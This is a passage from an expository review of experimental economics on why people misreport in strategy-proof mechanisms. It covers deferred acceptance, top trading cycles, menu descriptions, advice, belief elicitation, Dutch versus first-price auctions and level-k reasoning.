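Such a mistake harms an applicant only if she would have got the place she misranked. The Israeli scholarships for master's students were worth about 2,000 to 23,000 dollars a year, but the system awarded only 60 funded places in two years. Applicants whom no programme would accept were twice as likely to misreport, and they lost nothing by it. Hassidim and colleagues still judged that a non-negligible number of applicants gave up a scholarship.

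Li's data on ranked lists of money prizes give a more direct measure of the losses. Misreporting was associated with an average loss of about a third of average earnings. The same person was about three times as likely to misreport with the lowest priority score as with the highest. *The mechanism is truthful, why aren't you*, a 2017 review of several markets, reports a similar pattern in the field, where misreporting recurs among people with lower cognitive ability and people who expect stronger competition.

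### Why a tentative acceptance is not obvious

A format that made honest play obviously dominant might fix this, but having students apply to one school at a time does not achieve that. Suppose Ann does not know what the others want. If she applies first to Z, her favourite, she could lose it to Cleo, find that Ben has taken Y, and end up at X. If she applies to Y first, she might keep it. The best result of departing from honesty is better than the worst result of honesty, which obvious dominance does not allow.

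Z's tentative acceptance doesn't guarantee Ann a place, whereas a pick in turn would. But schools have to be able to replace students they have tentatively accepted, because otherwise a failed application could make Ann lose a place at another school, as happened to Cleo under immediate acceptance. Tentative acceptance therefore makes honesty a dominant strategy but also keeps it from being obviously dominant.

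Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015), in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*, proved that in general no format can make a stable matching rule obviously strategy-proof for students. Only the deferred acceptance rule is both stable and strategy-proof for students, so they only had to rule out formats for that rule. With the priorities in the example, two possible rankings for each student are enough for the proof.

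| Student | One possible ranking | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Z, Y, X | Y, X, Z |
| Ben | X, Z, Y | Z, Y, X |
| Cleo | Y, X, Z | X, Z, Y |

In any format, someone has to be the first to reveal her ranking. The example is symmetrical, so suppose it is Ann, and her true ranking is Y, X, Z. If she acts on it, she can end up with X, because Cleo gets Y when Ben's ranking is Z, Y, X and Cleo's is Y, X, Z. If she acts as though her ranking were Z, Y, X, she can get Y, her true favourite, as in the opening example, where Ben and Cleo both have the ranking X, Z, Y. Honesty is therefore not obviously dominant for whoever reveals her ranking first. A format that worked for all rankings would also have to work for these, so no such format exists.

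Li's proof that top trading cycles has no OSP version with three or more owners relies on the same problem of who moves first. In stable matching, the problem arises whenever some three schools rank some three students in the circular way shown here. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski show that such a ranking is almost certain to exist in large markets if priorities are random.

The exceptions are markets in which schools largely agree on how to rank students. If a single exam score determines every school's priorities, deferred acceptance gives the same result as letting students pick in order of their scores. More generally, an OSP format exists if priorities contain no cycle, where a cycle means that one school ranks Ann above Ben above Cleo while another ranks Cleo above Ann. Without cycles, the schools' top priorities are held by at most two students at a time. The procedure can ask each of them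 whether her favourite school is one where she comes first, and if so, assign it to her permanently.

### Choosing one school at a time

Because OSP formats are so rare here, experimenters have tried formats that share only their simplest feature, choosing a favourite from a menu. In step-by-step deferred acceptance, a student applies to one school and, if it rejects her, chooses another. In theory this weakens the incentive to be honest, because honest play is now only an equilibrium. It is best if the others also choose according to some fixed ranking, but may not be otherwise.

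To see why, suppose Ann starts with Z, her true favourite, while Ben also starts with Z and Cleo starts with Y. Z rejects Ben. Ben plans to try Y if Z rejects him in the first round and X if it rejects him later, so he goes to Y and pushes out Cleo, who goes to Z and pushes out Ann. Y then rejects Ann, and she ends up at X. If Ann had started with Y instead, Y would have rejected her in favour of Cleo, and she would have taken Z from Ben in the second round. Ben would have gone to X, and Ann would have kept Z. No single ranking could produce Ben's plan, so a procedure that collects rankings in advance rules it out.

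*Iterative versus standard deferred acceptance* (Bó and Hakimov, 2020) and a 2019 study by Klijn, Pais and Vorsatz nevertheless both found more honest play and more stable results in the step-by-step version than in the ranked-list version. According to *Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler* (Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura, 2026), Bó and Hakimov attributed most of the gain to feedback, because a student who skips her favourite school and is then turned away elsewhere can still apply to it. But Chernulich and colleagues also report that in an earlier step-by-step experiment by Echenique, Wilson and Yariv, participants often skipped preferred options and only about half of the results were stable.

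*Pick-an-object Mechanisms* (Bó and Hakimov 2020, published in a journal in 2024) extended the idea to other rules. Everyone picks an object from a menu, and anyone who loses her pick chooses again from what is left. In the experiment, 296 students in Berlin competed in groups of eight for eight objects, worth from 22 euros for a student's favourite to 1 euro for her least favourite. Some groups submitted ranked lists, some used the pick-an-object format and, for rules that have one, some used an OSP format.

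| Rule | Truthful with ranked lists | Truthful with pick-an-object | Truthful with OSP format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top trading cycles, cyclic priorities | 35% | 55% | No such format |
| Top trading cycles, acyclic priorities | 56% | 67% | 77% |
| Serial dictatorship | 72% | 75% | 98% |

Part of the gain for top trading cycles comes from how truthful play is counted, because a list offers more chances for a visible mistake, as it did in Li's prize game. If a list counts as truthful when it is honest down to the object the person received, the share of truthful lists under cyclic priorities rises from 35 to 46 percent. The gain from picking is then 9 points, which is still statistically significant. With acyclic priorities, the same adjustment removes the gain.

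The serial dictatorship results suggest that it matters whether a pick is final. Bó and Hakimov had conjectured that OSP formats do well because people simply pick a favourite from a menu. Both sequential formats have that feature, but the pick is final only in the OSP format, where truthful play was 23 points higher. The OSP groups had already played 14 rounds of another OSP game, which may have helped them, although Bó and Hakimov cite a similar rate from an experiment in which people played only this format.

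Whether a choice was final also mattered within the OSP version of top trading cycles. People played honestly 93 percent of the time when they could claim their favourite object immediately, but 56 percent of the time when they first had to decline everything on offer and wait, about the same as with ranked lists. This supports Pycia and Troyan's view that having to plan ahead makes a mechanism hard, even when the dominant strategy is obvious in Li's sense.

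The pick-an-object format did better on results than on honesty. With cyclic priorities, people got their 2.58th choice on average, compared with their 2.87th with ranked lists. In serial dictatorship, its average was about the same as the OSP format's, because many wrong picks did no harm. If someone wrongly picks an object and a higher-priority person then takes it, the first person picks again.

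Chernulich and colleagues found that choosing step by step can also make things worse. In their experiment, 200 students in Osaka traded five objects arranged on a line, such as appointment slots in order of time. Each student started with one object, had a favourite, and liked the others less the farther they were from it. The experiment compared top trading cycles with the Crawler, in which people move toward their favourite by swapping with a neighbour. Only the step-by-step Crawler is OSP, because a student can always keep what she holds and never has to move past her favourite.

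| Format | Total payoff, as a share of payoff under honest play | Truthful first choices |
|---|---|---|
| Top trading cycles, ranked list | 86.3% | 69.3% |
| Top trading cycles, step by step | 80.5% | 52.3% |
| Crawler, ranked list | 81.0% | 55.1% |
| Crawler, step by step | 93.3% | 94.2% |

The experimenters chose the preferences so that honest play would lead to the same allocation in all four formats, so the payoff differences come from behaviour. But the Crawler's lead over ranked-list top trading cycles is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for similarities among people in the same session, and each format had only two sessions. The step-by-step Crawler also did not have the most people who were truthful at every decision.

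This step-by-step version of top trading cycles did worse than a list, even though honest picking was a dominant strategy because nobody saw anyone else's choices. Step-by-step deferred acceptance did better than a list despite having no dominant strategy, so dominance alone is a poor guide to which format people will handle well. A simpler explanation for the opposite results for top trading cycles in Berlin and Osaka may be that in Osaka, a student who lost her pick could choose only from the objects next to it, and the lists had to fit the line, which ruled out many wrong rankings.

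There may be an easy argument for filling in a ranked list honestly. If Ann swaps two adjacent schools on her list, her assignment changes only if she could have got either one, and then the honest order gets her the better of the two. Zhang points out that this argument holds for deferred acceptance, top trading cycles and serial dictatorship, so it cannot explain why truthful ranking was twice as common under serial dictatorship as under top trading cycles in Berlin.

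### Mistakes or fear of disappointment

Some economists argue that an untruthful list, described above as an error, may be a sensible choice for someone who dislikes disappointment. A student who ranks a popular school first starts to hope for it, so a rejection hurts. She can avoid that disappointment by leaving the school off her list.

Suppose a student values the popular school at 10 and a safe one at 6, and has a 10 percent chance at the popular one. Listing it first raises the expected value of her place by 0.4. In a common model of disappointment, she compares the place she gets with each place she might have got, weighted by its probability. Her expected disappointment is then $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 4 = 0.36$, and her expected pleasant surprise is the same. If disappointment counts three times as much as pleasant surprise, the net loss is 0.72, which exceeds the 0.4 gain, so she does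 better to leave the school out. With a 60 percent chance, the gain is 2.4 and the net loss is 1.92, so she does better to list it.

This would explain why people with poor chances misreport more. In a reanalysis of Li's ranked-list data, a model with this kind of loss aversion also fits substantially better than one without it. Kloosterman and Troyan (2023) propose a different motive: people enjoy the same object more if they ranked it higher. Someone who wants to be able to say she got her first choice might put a school that is likely to admit her at the top. Under either motive, honest ranking may no longer be a dominant strategy, and persuading an applicant to rank honestly could make her worse off.

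The gap between lists and picking in turn cannot show whether people misreport on lists because they make errors or because they fear disappointment. Someone who picks in turn sees what is left, so she doesn't risk hoping for something she can't get, and fewer errors would look the same in the data as less fear of disappointment. The link between misreporting and low priority cannot separate the two explanations either, because someone who wrongly believes that a long shot "wastes" her first place will also misreport more when her chances are poor.

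Applicants' stated reasons are more informative. In a survey after the 2014 Israeli match, 18 percent of respondents thought there was a strategic advantage in ranking programmes where they had a better chance, and most of those who did could not say why. They seem to have misunderstood the rules. An experiment could also look at people who know they will choose first. They are certain to get whatever they rank at the top, so they have no reason to misreport out of fear of disappointment. If they rank a smaller money prize above a larger one, it is probably a mistake.

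A more general test would be to explain to people why ranking honestly gets them the best place they can have, and then let them revise their lists. Those who had misunderstood the procedure should change their rankings, while those who were protecting themselves from disappointment should keep theirs.

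## Can a better description replace a better format?

Often a designer can't change the format but can still change the instructions. Deferred acceptance, for example, generally has no obviously strategy-proof format, but any strategy-proof mechanism can come with a clearer explanation, or with a plain statement that no one can gain by lying. The passive clock in Berlin improved bidding without changing payoffs, so better wording might also improve behavior, and with less effort than a new format. Standard theory predicts no improvement in either case, because payoffs stay the same.

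### Describing a mechanism by its menu

The usual description of a mechanism explains how everybody's reports determine everybody's outcomes. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) proposes describing it to one participant at a time. The other participants' reports determine her menu, the set of outcomes she could still get. She then gets the outcome on the menu that she ranked highest in her own report.

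Write $t_i$ for participant $i$'s report, $t_{-i}$ for everybody else's and $g$ for the rule that turns reports into outcomes. Her menu is

$$M_i(t_{-i}) = \{\, g(t_i', t_{-i}) : t_i' \text{ is a report she could make} \,\}.$$

The menu depends only on $t_{-i}$, so she cannot change it by lying. A direct mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when an honest report always gets her an outcome she likes at least as much as anything else on her menu, so every strategy-proof direct mechanism has a description of this kind. The two descriptions of the second-price auction might read as follows.

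| Traditional description | Menu description |
|---|---|
| You and the other bidders each hand in one bid. | You and the other bidders each hand in one bid. |
| The person with the highest bid wins the painting. | Your price is the highest bid that anyone else has made. |
| The winner pays the second-highest bid. Everybody else gets nothing and pays nothing. | If your bid is above your price, you win the painting and pay your price. Otherwise you get nothing and pay nothing. |

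Apart from ties, both columns give the same result for every set of bids. If a bidder values the painting at 10 dollars and her rivals bid 7 and 9, her menu is a choice between paying 9 dollars for the painting and paying nothing and not getting it. Her bid only determines which of these she gets, and a bid of 10 gets her the best option whatever the price turns out to be. This is Vickrey's argument. The menu wording gives her its first step, that the price doesn't depend on her own bid, while a reader of the traditional wording has to work that out.

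The same approach works for median voting, in which each voter names a point on a line, such as a tax rate, and the middle vote becomes the outcome. Suppose four voters name 2, 4, 7 and 9. A fifth voter can bring about only outcomes from 4 to 7, and she gets the point in that range closest to her vote. If she wants 8, an honest vote gets her 7, and so does an exaggerated vote of 10.

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas tested both descriptions on 200 participants. In median voting, the rate of truthful play was 70 percent with the traditional description and 80 percent with the menu description. In the second-price auction, it was 37 percent with the traditional description and 34 percent with the menu description. The gain in voting is encouraging, but 200 people is a small sample for estimating a ten-point difference.

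A menu might help voters but not bidders because a voter who understands her menu only has to ask for the point she wants. A bidder still has to turn "buy if the price is below 10 dollars" into a single number before she knows the price. A clock auction spares her this step by presenting one price after another. People also bring habits to auctions that they probably don't bring to median votes. Li warns that a new mechanism may be "deceptively familiar", so that participants apply rules of thumb that don't suit it. Someone who thinks of bidding as a contest may read that her price is the highest rival bid and still add a dollar to her bid to be safe.

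### Explaining deferred acceptance

A student's menu in deferred acceptance is harder to describe. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas found a fairly simple way to do it, but they also proved that such a description has to differ substantially from the traditional one. Their method leaves the student out and runs the procedure with schools applying to students instead of the reverse. Her menu is the set of schools that end up with a free place or with someone who has lower priority than she does.

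Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo have the same priorities and preferences as before, and we run the procedure without Ann. X and Y apply to Ben, and Z applies to Cleo. Ben keeps X, his favourite, so Y applies to Cleo, who rejects it because she prefers Z. Ann's menu is therefore Y, which is still empty, and X, where she has priority over Ben. Z is not on it because she does not have priority over Cleo there. Ann prefers Y to X, and deferred acceptance also assigns her to Y. The calculation shows that no list could have got Ann into Z. But it gives only Ann's result, and finding Ben's requires running the procedure again without Ben.

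Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, compared five sets of instructions in an experiment with 542 participants. They separately measured whether people could work out the procedure's results, whether they understood that honesty was their best strategy (strategy-proofness), and whether they ranked honestly. With the help of an interactive display, many participants learned to calculate the results correctly, but this did not mean that they understood strategy-proofness.

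The most effective explanation was a stripped-down menu description. It said only that other people's rankings and the schools' priorities determine a set of schools, and that a student gets the school she ranked highest in that set. It did not explain how the procedure works. Participants who read it scored 71 percent on the measure of understanding, compared with 62 percent for those who read a textbook definition of strategy-proofness and 54 percent for those who read neither.

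The rankings changed much less. Only 48 to 59 percent of play was honest, depending on the instructions. Participants whose understanding was above a certain threshold played the dominant strategy, which is some evidence against the idea that people misreport mainly to protect themselves from disappointment. It is weaker evidence that explanations work, since careful people may both understand more and rank more honestly, whichever instructions they read.

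### Advice, and whether people follow it blindly

The simplest message recommends honesty without giving reasons. *The net effect of advice on strategy-proof mechanisms* (Masuda, Mikami and colleagues, 2022) tested such advice on students in Osaka. Groups of three bid for two identical units, and each bidder had one value for a first unit and a lower or equal value for a second. In Vickrey's auction for several units, a bidder who wins one unit pays the highest of her rivals' losing bids, and a bidder who wins both pays the sum of the two highest. Bidding one's true values is a dominant strategy.

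Before bidding, students answered 17 questions about the rules. Some then received a sheet with the advice that, whatever the others bid, "you can maximize your earnings by bidding your valuations as they are". They were asked to consider whether the advice was true and to decide for themselves whether to follow it. The students then played 25 paid rounds with changing partners.

A student might follow such advice only because it comes from the experimenter. To measure this, Masuda and colleagues gave the same advice in a pay-your-bid auction, where it is false because a bidder who bids her value and wins pays what the unit is worth to her and earns nothing.

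| Auction | Truthful bids without advice | Truthful bids with advice | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey | 20.6% | 46.9% | 26.3 |
| Pay-your-bid | 5.8% | 8.3% | 2.5 |

Masuda and colleagues treat the 2.5 points as obedience and the remaining 23.8 as the effect of understanding. The quiz scores give this some support. The advice raised truthful bidding by 31 points among students who answered every question about the Vickrey auction correctly, and by 16 points among the others. But when they allowed for lasting differences between individuals, the link between quiz scores and the effect of advice was no longer significant.

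The comparison with the pay-your-bid auction probably understates how readily students follow advice without understanding it. More than 80 percent of students in that auction had a perfect quiz score, and anyone who knows that she pays her own bid can see that the advice would leave her with no profit. The advice has no such obvious flaw in the Vickrey auction, so the same student might trust it there without knowing why it is right. A better test would give Vickrey bidders plausible but bad advice, such as adding 50 yen to each value. Because experimental economists avoid deceiving participants, they would have to tell bidders that the advice may be true or false.

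If a designer only wants honest bids, it may be enough that bidders follow the advice. But bids above value fell from 63 percent of all bids in the Vickrey auction to 45 percent, which is still a lot of overbidding. The size of the effect is also less certain than the published confidence intervals suggest, because they treat thousands of bids as independent although only 111 people made them.

Masuda and colleagues also adapted the advice to a rising-price version of the Vickrey auction in which honest bidding is an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy, and truthful bidding again increased. Advice can therefore help in mechanisms that a menu description could not make strategy-proof. It has worked less well outside the laboratory, since many applicants in the Israeli psychology match misreported their preferences despite repeated advice to rank honestly.

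More explanation isn't always better. According to Masuda and colleagues, Guillen and Hakimov found that telling people a matching mechanism was strategy-proof made them more honest, while explaining the mechanism in detail made them less honest.

### Asking people what something is worth

Economists use strategy-proof mechanisms to measure people's values as well as to sell things. In the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, someone who owns an object names the lowest price she would accept. A random draw then produces an offer. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the object for the offered amount, and otherwise she keeps it. The procedure works like a second-price auction in which a random price replaces the rivals' bids, so naming her true value is a dominant strategy.

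Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, tested the procedure on an object whose value participants knew. They gave participants a card redeemable for 2 dollars and asked them to name a selling price. Only about one in six named a price within five cents of 2 dollars. Many of the others seem to have thought they would receive the price they named, as in an ordinary sale.

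That misunderstanding leads to reasonable wrong answers. Suppose offers are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 6 dollars. A seller who believes that she gets her own price $p$ whenever the offer is higher expects a profit of $(p-2)(6-p)/6$ dollars over the card's 2-dollar value, so she asks for 4 dollars. If she had been selling a mug instead of a card, the experimenter could easily have concluded that she valued it highly.

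A price list collects the same information one row at a time. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, measured students' attitudes to risk with a list in which every row offered a choice between a 50% chance of winning $8 and a sure payment, which rose from $0 to $8 in steps of 80 cents. A student who chooses the gamble over sure payments up to $3.20 and takes the money from $4 up shows that she values the gamble at between $3.20 and $4. If one row is drawn at random to determine her payment, her switching point serves the same purpose as the price she would name in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure.

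The list shows the cases that a participant in the other procedure has to imagine. In each row she compares only two options, and she is unlikely to mistake the sure payment for something she sets herself. But she fills in the whole list before she knows which row counts, so her dominant strategy is still not obvious in Li's sense. If the experimenter drew the row first and showed her only that row, she would face a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. This would pass even the strictest tests of simplicity, but the experimenter would learn only whether her value was above or below that amount. Lists also don't guarantee accuracy, as the low bids on Harstad's price list showed.

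### When the incentives do harm

Danz and colleagues were mainly interested in how to measure beliefs. They studied the binarized scoring rule, which many experimenters now prefer because it does not depend on people's attitudes to risk. A computer picks a red or a blue urn, and the participant reports a probability $q$ that it is the red one. She wins 8 dollars with probability $1-(1-q)^2$ if the urn is red and $1-q^2$ if it is blue. If her true belief is $\pi$, her overall chance of winning is

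$$\pi\big(1-(1-q)^2\big) + (1-\pi)\big(1-q^2\big) = 1 - \pi(1-\pi) - (q-\pi)^2,$$

which is highest when $q = \pi$. With a true belief of 80 percent, some possible reports have these consequences.

| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
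| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The students, in Pittsburgh, first made a report that needed no reasoning about the urns, because they only had to repeat the true chance of red shown on the screen. Danz and colleagues could therefore identify every false report. All groups read that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning, but they differed in what else they learned about the payment. Each group below had about 60 students.

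| What students knew about the payment | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the true chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only that accuracy was best | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Exact chances of winning for any report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

The numbers nearly doubled the rate of false reports and pulled the reports towards 50 percent. The table of chances may explain this. Someone who reports 70 percent instead of an honest 80 loses 5 points if the urn is red and gains 15 if it is blue. Because red is more likely, honesty is still better, but only by one point on average. Several students explained afterwards that a report of 50 percent secured a 75 percent chance either way, and one thought this would make the most money.

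The calculator combined the two chances into one. It removed the pull towards the centre and seems to have reduced false reports, although the overall reduction was not statistically significant. By the paper's rough calculation, about 38 percent of the false reports with full information came from the task itself, 25 percent from trouble combining the two chances, and 37 percent from some other effect of the incentives. A student who dislikes the gap between 96 and 36 percent may prefer a more even gamble. Her report would then be a choice and not an error, but it would distort a measurement of beliefs just as much.

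Danz and colleagues conclude that a rule must do more than make honesty optimal in theory, and they propose two modest conditions for what they call behavioural incentive compatibility. Telling people about the incentives should make them more truthful, and most people should pick the supposedly best option when they choose directly among the payoffs. The binarized scoring rule failed the first condition in the urn experiment. To test the second, Danz and colleagues gave students a fixed chance of red and asked them to choose one of the pairs of lotteries behind the rule, without mentioning beliefs. The large majority did not choose the pair that maximised their chance of winning, and their choices again leaned towards the centre.

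The second condition separates the effect of the payoffs from that of the wording. If people choose badly even from a bare list of payoffs, a clearer explanation of the reporting task will not help much. Other economists use the term differently. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) applies it to the assumption that people pursue their incentives subject to imperfections that the economist includes in the model.

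Distorted reports can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which men were more confident than women about their performance, which helped explain why men more often chose to compete in a tournament. They found both results again when they gave participants no numbers about the payment. When they included the numbers, the gap in confidence disappeared and confidence no longer helped explain who competed.

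*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias towards the centre, but only in the original data. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, a wider review by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), finds that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs fail these tests and that their incentives discourage honesty. Elaborate incentives may not be necessary. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared them online with simply asking people, and the theoretically better methods did not always produce better data, according to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary on a research centre's blog.

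The most honest students in the Pittsburgh experiment were those who knew least about how their answers affected their pay. All 60 could ask to see the payment rule afterwards, but only one did. Their honesty seems to have come more from trust, or from a habit of copying a number from the screen, than from understanding. An experimenter can rely on that for half an hour, but an auctioneer can't keep the pricing rule secret from bidders. Trust also declined when students saw results. Another group started without numbers but learned after each round what chance of winning its reports had earned. Its share of false reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two.

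## What changes when there is no dominant strategy?

Under a pay-your-bid rule, there is no dominant strategy because the best bid depends on what rivals will do. The format can then also affect behavior by changing what bidders expect of one another. This makes it harder to tell whether a bid is a mistake or a reasonable response to an unusual expectation.

### Two ways to name a price

In a first-price auction, a bidder offers less than her value, accepting a smaller chance of winning in exchange for a better price. She faces the same trade-off in a Dutch auction as the price falls. *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* (Feffer and Tokarski, 2026) explains that in both formats a bidder chooses the price at which she will buy. She writes that price down in a first-price auction and waits for it in a Dutch auction. Milgrom and Weber (1982) put this equivalence first among the main conclusions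 of the standard theory of auctions.

A bidder's best plan does not change as the clock falls, even though she learns from each new price that nobody took the object at the last one. Suppose she values a painting at 10 dollars and her one rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 dollars. A sealed bid of $b$ wins with probability $b/10$, so she expects to gain $(10-b)\,b/10$, which is largest at 5 dollars.

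Suppose the price on the clock has reached 6 dollars. She can stop the clock and gain 4 dollars. If she waits for the price to fall to 5, she gains 5 with probability 5/6, or 4.17 on average, so she waits. At 5 dollars, she can gain 5 for certain or wait for a 4/5 chance of gaining 6, which is worth 4.80 on average, so she stops the clock. Because the rival has not stopped the clock, her chance of winning at every lower price has risen in the same proportion, so those prices rank in the same order as before the auction began.

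### Does the falling clock raise or lower the price?

In an early test of the equivalence, *Incentives and Behavior in English, Dutch and Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Coppinger, Smith and Titus (1980) found that people seemed to treat the rising auction and the second-price sealed bid alike, but perhaps not the Dutch auction and the first-price sealed bid. Later experiments overturned the first finding and confirmed the second.

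Cox, Roberson and Smith (1982) gave buyers values between 10 cents and 16.90 dollars. In one Dutch treatment, described in EconPort's *Dutch Auction and First-Price Sealed-Bid Auction*, the price started at 17.70 dollars and fell by 40 cents every two seconds. Prices were significantly higher in the sealed-bid auctions than in the Dutch auctions, by 3 to 5 percent.

They offered two explanations. Some participants said they enjoyed the suspense, which might be why they let the clock run a little longer. Or participants might have misjudged the risk of waiting. When the bidder in the painting example reaches 5 dollars, the chance that her rival will stop the clock within the next dollar is one in five. If she still thinks it is one in ten, as it was at the start, she values waiting at 5.40 dollars and lets the price fall too far.

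Higher stakes should make suspense matter less. In *A Test that Discriminates Between Two Models of the Dutch-First Auction Non-Isomorphism*, Cox, Smith and Walker (1983) tripled the payoffs, found no significant effect and rejected the suspense explanation.

Outside the laboratory, the revenue gap reversed. Lucking-Reiley (1999), in *Using Field Experiments to Test Equivalence between Auction Formats*, sold matched pairs of collectible trading cards over the internet, one card of each pair in each format. The Dutch auctions earned 30 percent more. Their prices also fell far more slowly than in the laboratory, by about 5 percent a day.

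Katok and Kwasnica (2007), in *Time is money*, varied only how fast the price fell in Dutch auctions. Groups of three at Harvard Business School bid for an object worth between 1 and 100 tokens to each bidder. The price started at 100 tokens and dropped by 5 every 1, 10 or 30 seconds.

| Format | Average price, in tokens | Sales to the bidder with the highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, a price cut every second | 58.9 | 85% |
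| Dutch, a price cut every 10 seconds | 62.9 | 88% |
| Dutch, a price cut every 30 seconds | 66.6 | 90% |
| First-price sealed bid | 64.9 | 89% |

Sellers earned significantly less with the two faster clocks than with the sealed bid, and 2 percent more with the slowest clock, a difference of borderline significance. Slow reactions do not explain the low prices. Bidders on the fastest clock did not learn to stop it significantly earlier over 21 rounds, and prices were also low on the 10-second clock, which left plenty of time to react.

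Katok and Kwasnica explain the pattern with a model in which each tick of the clock brings some enjoyment, $a$, and each second of waiting has a cost, $c$. If $N$ bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the clock ticks every $d$ seconds, the equilibrium is to stop it at

$$b(v) = \frac{N-1}{N + a - cd}\,v.$$

Without $a$ and $c$, this is the usual first-price bid. Slower ticks raise the cost of waiting and so raise the bid. The estimates are 0.27 tokens of enjoyment per tick and 0.0143 tokens of waiting cost per second, so the two formats should raise the same revenue when the clock ticks about every 19 seconds. The estimated waiting cost is about 5 dollars an hour, which is plausible for students who want to go home.

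The enjoyment half of the model is less convincing, because the results with tripled payoffs count against it. Katok and Kwasnica also doubt the rival explanation, that bidders misjudge probabilities, because they see no reason why this should depend on the clock's speed. But their argument only rules out misjudgment as the cause of the differences between speeds. Misjudgment could still lower prices by a similar amount on every clock, while impatience raised them on the slow ones. In the formula, such a constant error would be indistinguishable from $a$.

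Clock speed can therefore reverse the sign of the gap, but the gain was only 2 percent in the laboratory, compared with 30 percent on the internet, so other differences probably contributed. Lucking-Reiley's bidders did not know exactly how fast the price would fall, so cautious bidders may have bought early. They also had to keep coming back to check the price, and Carare and Rothkopf (2005) show in *Slow Dutch auctions* that a seller's revenue can rise with the cost of coming back. Internet users could also choose not to take part, while the students could not. In *Timing, Entry, and Revenue in Clock-Based Platform Markets*, Pitz and Ferraz (2026) point out that the textbook equivalence takes the trading outcome as given, although both participation and waiting matter in real markets such as the Dutch flower auctions.

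The effect of clock speed also depends on the number of bidders. In Katok and Kwasnica's model, a one-second clock costs the seller about 8 percent of revenue with three bidders and less than 1 percent with thirty, which may be one reason flower auctioneers can use fast clocks.

The display accounts for part of the gap between the two formats. Turocy, Watson and Battalio (2007), in *Framing the first-price auction*, made the screens as similar as they could and ran more rounds, but a difference remained. According to *Framing effects on bidding behavior in experimental first-price sealed-bid money auctions*, they also tried a sealed bid with a clock, and its revenue was between those of the other two. The passive clock in Berlin also closed only part of the gap between a sealed bid and a live clock.

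### Guessing how the others will bid

A format can affect a bidder through what she expects from her rivals, as well as through her own impatience. Economists often describe these expectations with level-k reasoning. A level-0 player is a naive model of how people act, usually someone who chooses at random. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. Players above level 0 understand the rules and calculate correctly, and their only error is that their model of the other players is too simple.

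Two formats that are equivalent in equilibrium can lead to different play if they give players different naive pictures of the game. Suppose two bidders have values between 0 and 1, and the chance that a value is below $v$ is $F(v) = v^2$, so high values are more common than low ones. In format A, they bid in a first-price auction. In format B, each reports a value to a clerk, who bids two thirds of the reported value for her in the same auction.

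In equilibrium, both formats produce bids of $2v/3$. If a bidder's rival bids two thirds of his value, her bid of $b$ in format A wins with probability $(3b/2)^2$, and $(v-b)\,b^2$ is largest at $b = 2v/3$. In format B, the clerk makes this bid for her if she reports her value honestly, so format B is the direct mechanism that the revelation principle constructs from format A.

Suppose both bidders are level-1. In format A, each expects the other to bid at random between 0 and 1, so a bid of $b$ wins with probability $b$. Each maximises $(v-b)\,b$ and bids $v/2$. In format B, each expects the other to report honestly, so a report of $r$ wins with probability $r^2$. Each maximises $(v - 2r/3)\,r^2$, which gives $r = v$, and the clerk bids $2v/3$. The higher of the two values averages 4/5, so switching from format A to format B raises the seller's expected revenue by a third, from 0.4 to 8/15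 (about 0.53).

The result depends entirely on the change in expectations.

| What a level-1 bidder expects from her rival | Her bid in format A | Her report in format B | The clerk's bid in format B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random number | $v/2$ | $3v/4$ | $v/2$ |
| His true value | $2v/3$ | $v$ | $2v/3$ |

If she expects the same behavior from her rival in both formats, she makes the same bid in both. The example therefore assumes that a form asking "what is it worth to you?" makes people expect honesty, while a form asking for a bid does not. That may well be true, but there is little evidence for it. *Behaviorally Optimal Auction Design* (Crawford, Kugler and colleagues, 2009) reports estimates that, in auction experiments where people named bids, 59 to 65 percent of bidders were level-1 players expecting random bids, and only 9 to 18 percent were level-1 players expecting honest ones.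 An experiment could test the assumption by asking bidders in both formats what they think their rival will enter.

Even when bidders expect others to bid randomly, a small change in the rules can affect their bids more than it would in equilibrium. Suppose the seller in format A refuses bids below 0.4. A level-1 bidder with a value of 1 now expects random bids between 0.4 and 1, so she raises her own bid from 0.50 to 0.70. In equilibrium, a bidder with the same value would raise hers only from 0.67 to 0.69.

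A dominant strategy removes this sensitivity. As Crawford and colleagues note, level-k bidders in a second-price auction bid the same as equilibrium bidders, so the level-k model cannot explain the overbidding seen in these auctions.

### Can a direct mechanism still replace any other?

The revelation principle lets a designer consider only mechanisms that ask for honest reports. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) shows that the principle fails for level-k players, even when the naive opponent their reasoning starts from names a random number in both formats. In its example, a buyer and a seller each have a value for an object that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In a double auction, the buyer names a bid and the seller an asking price. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade at the midpoint between the two.

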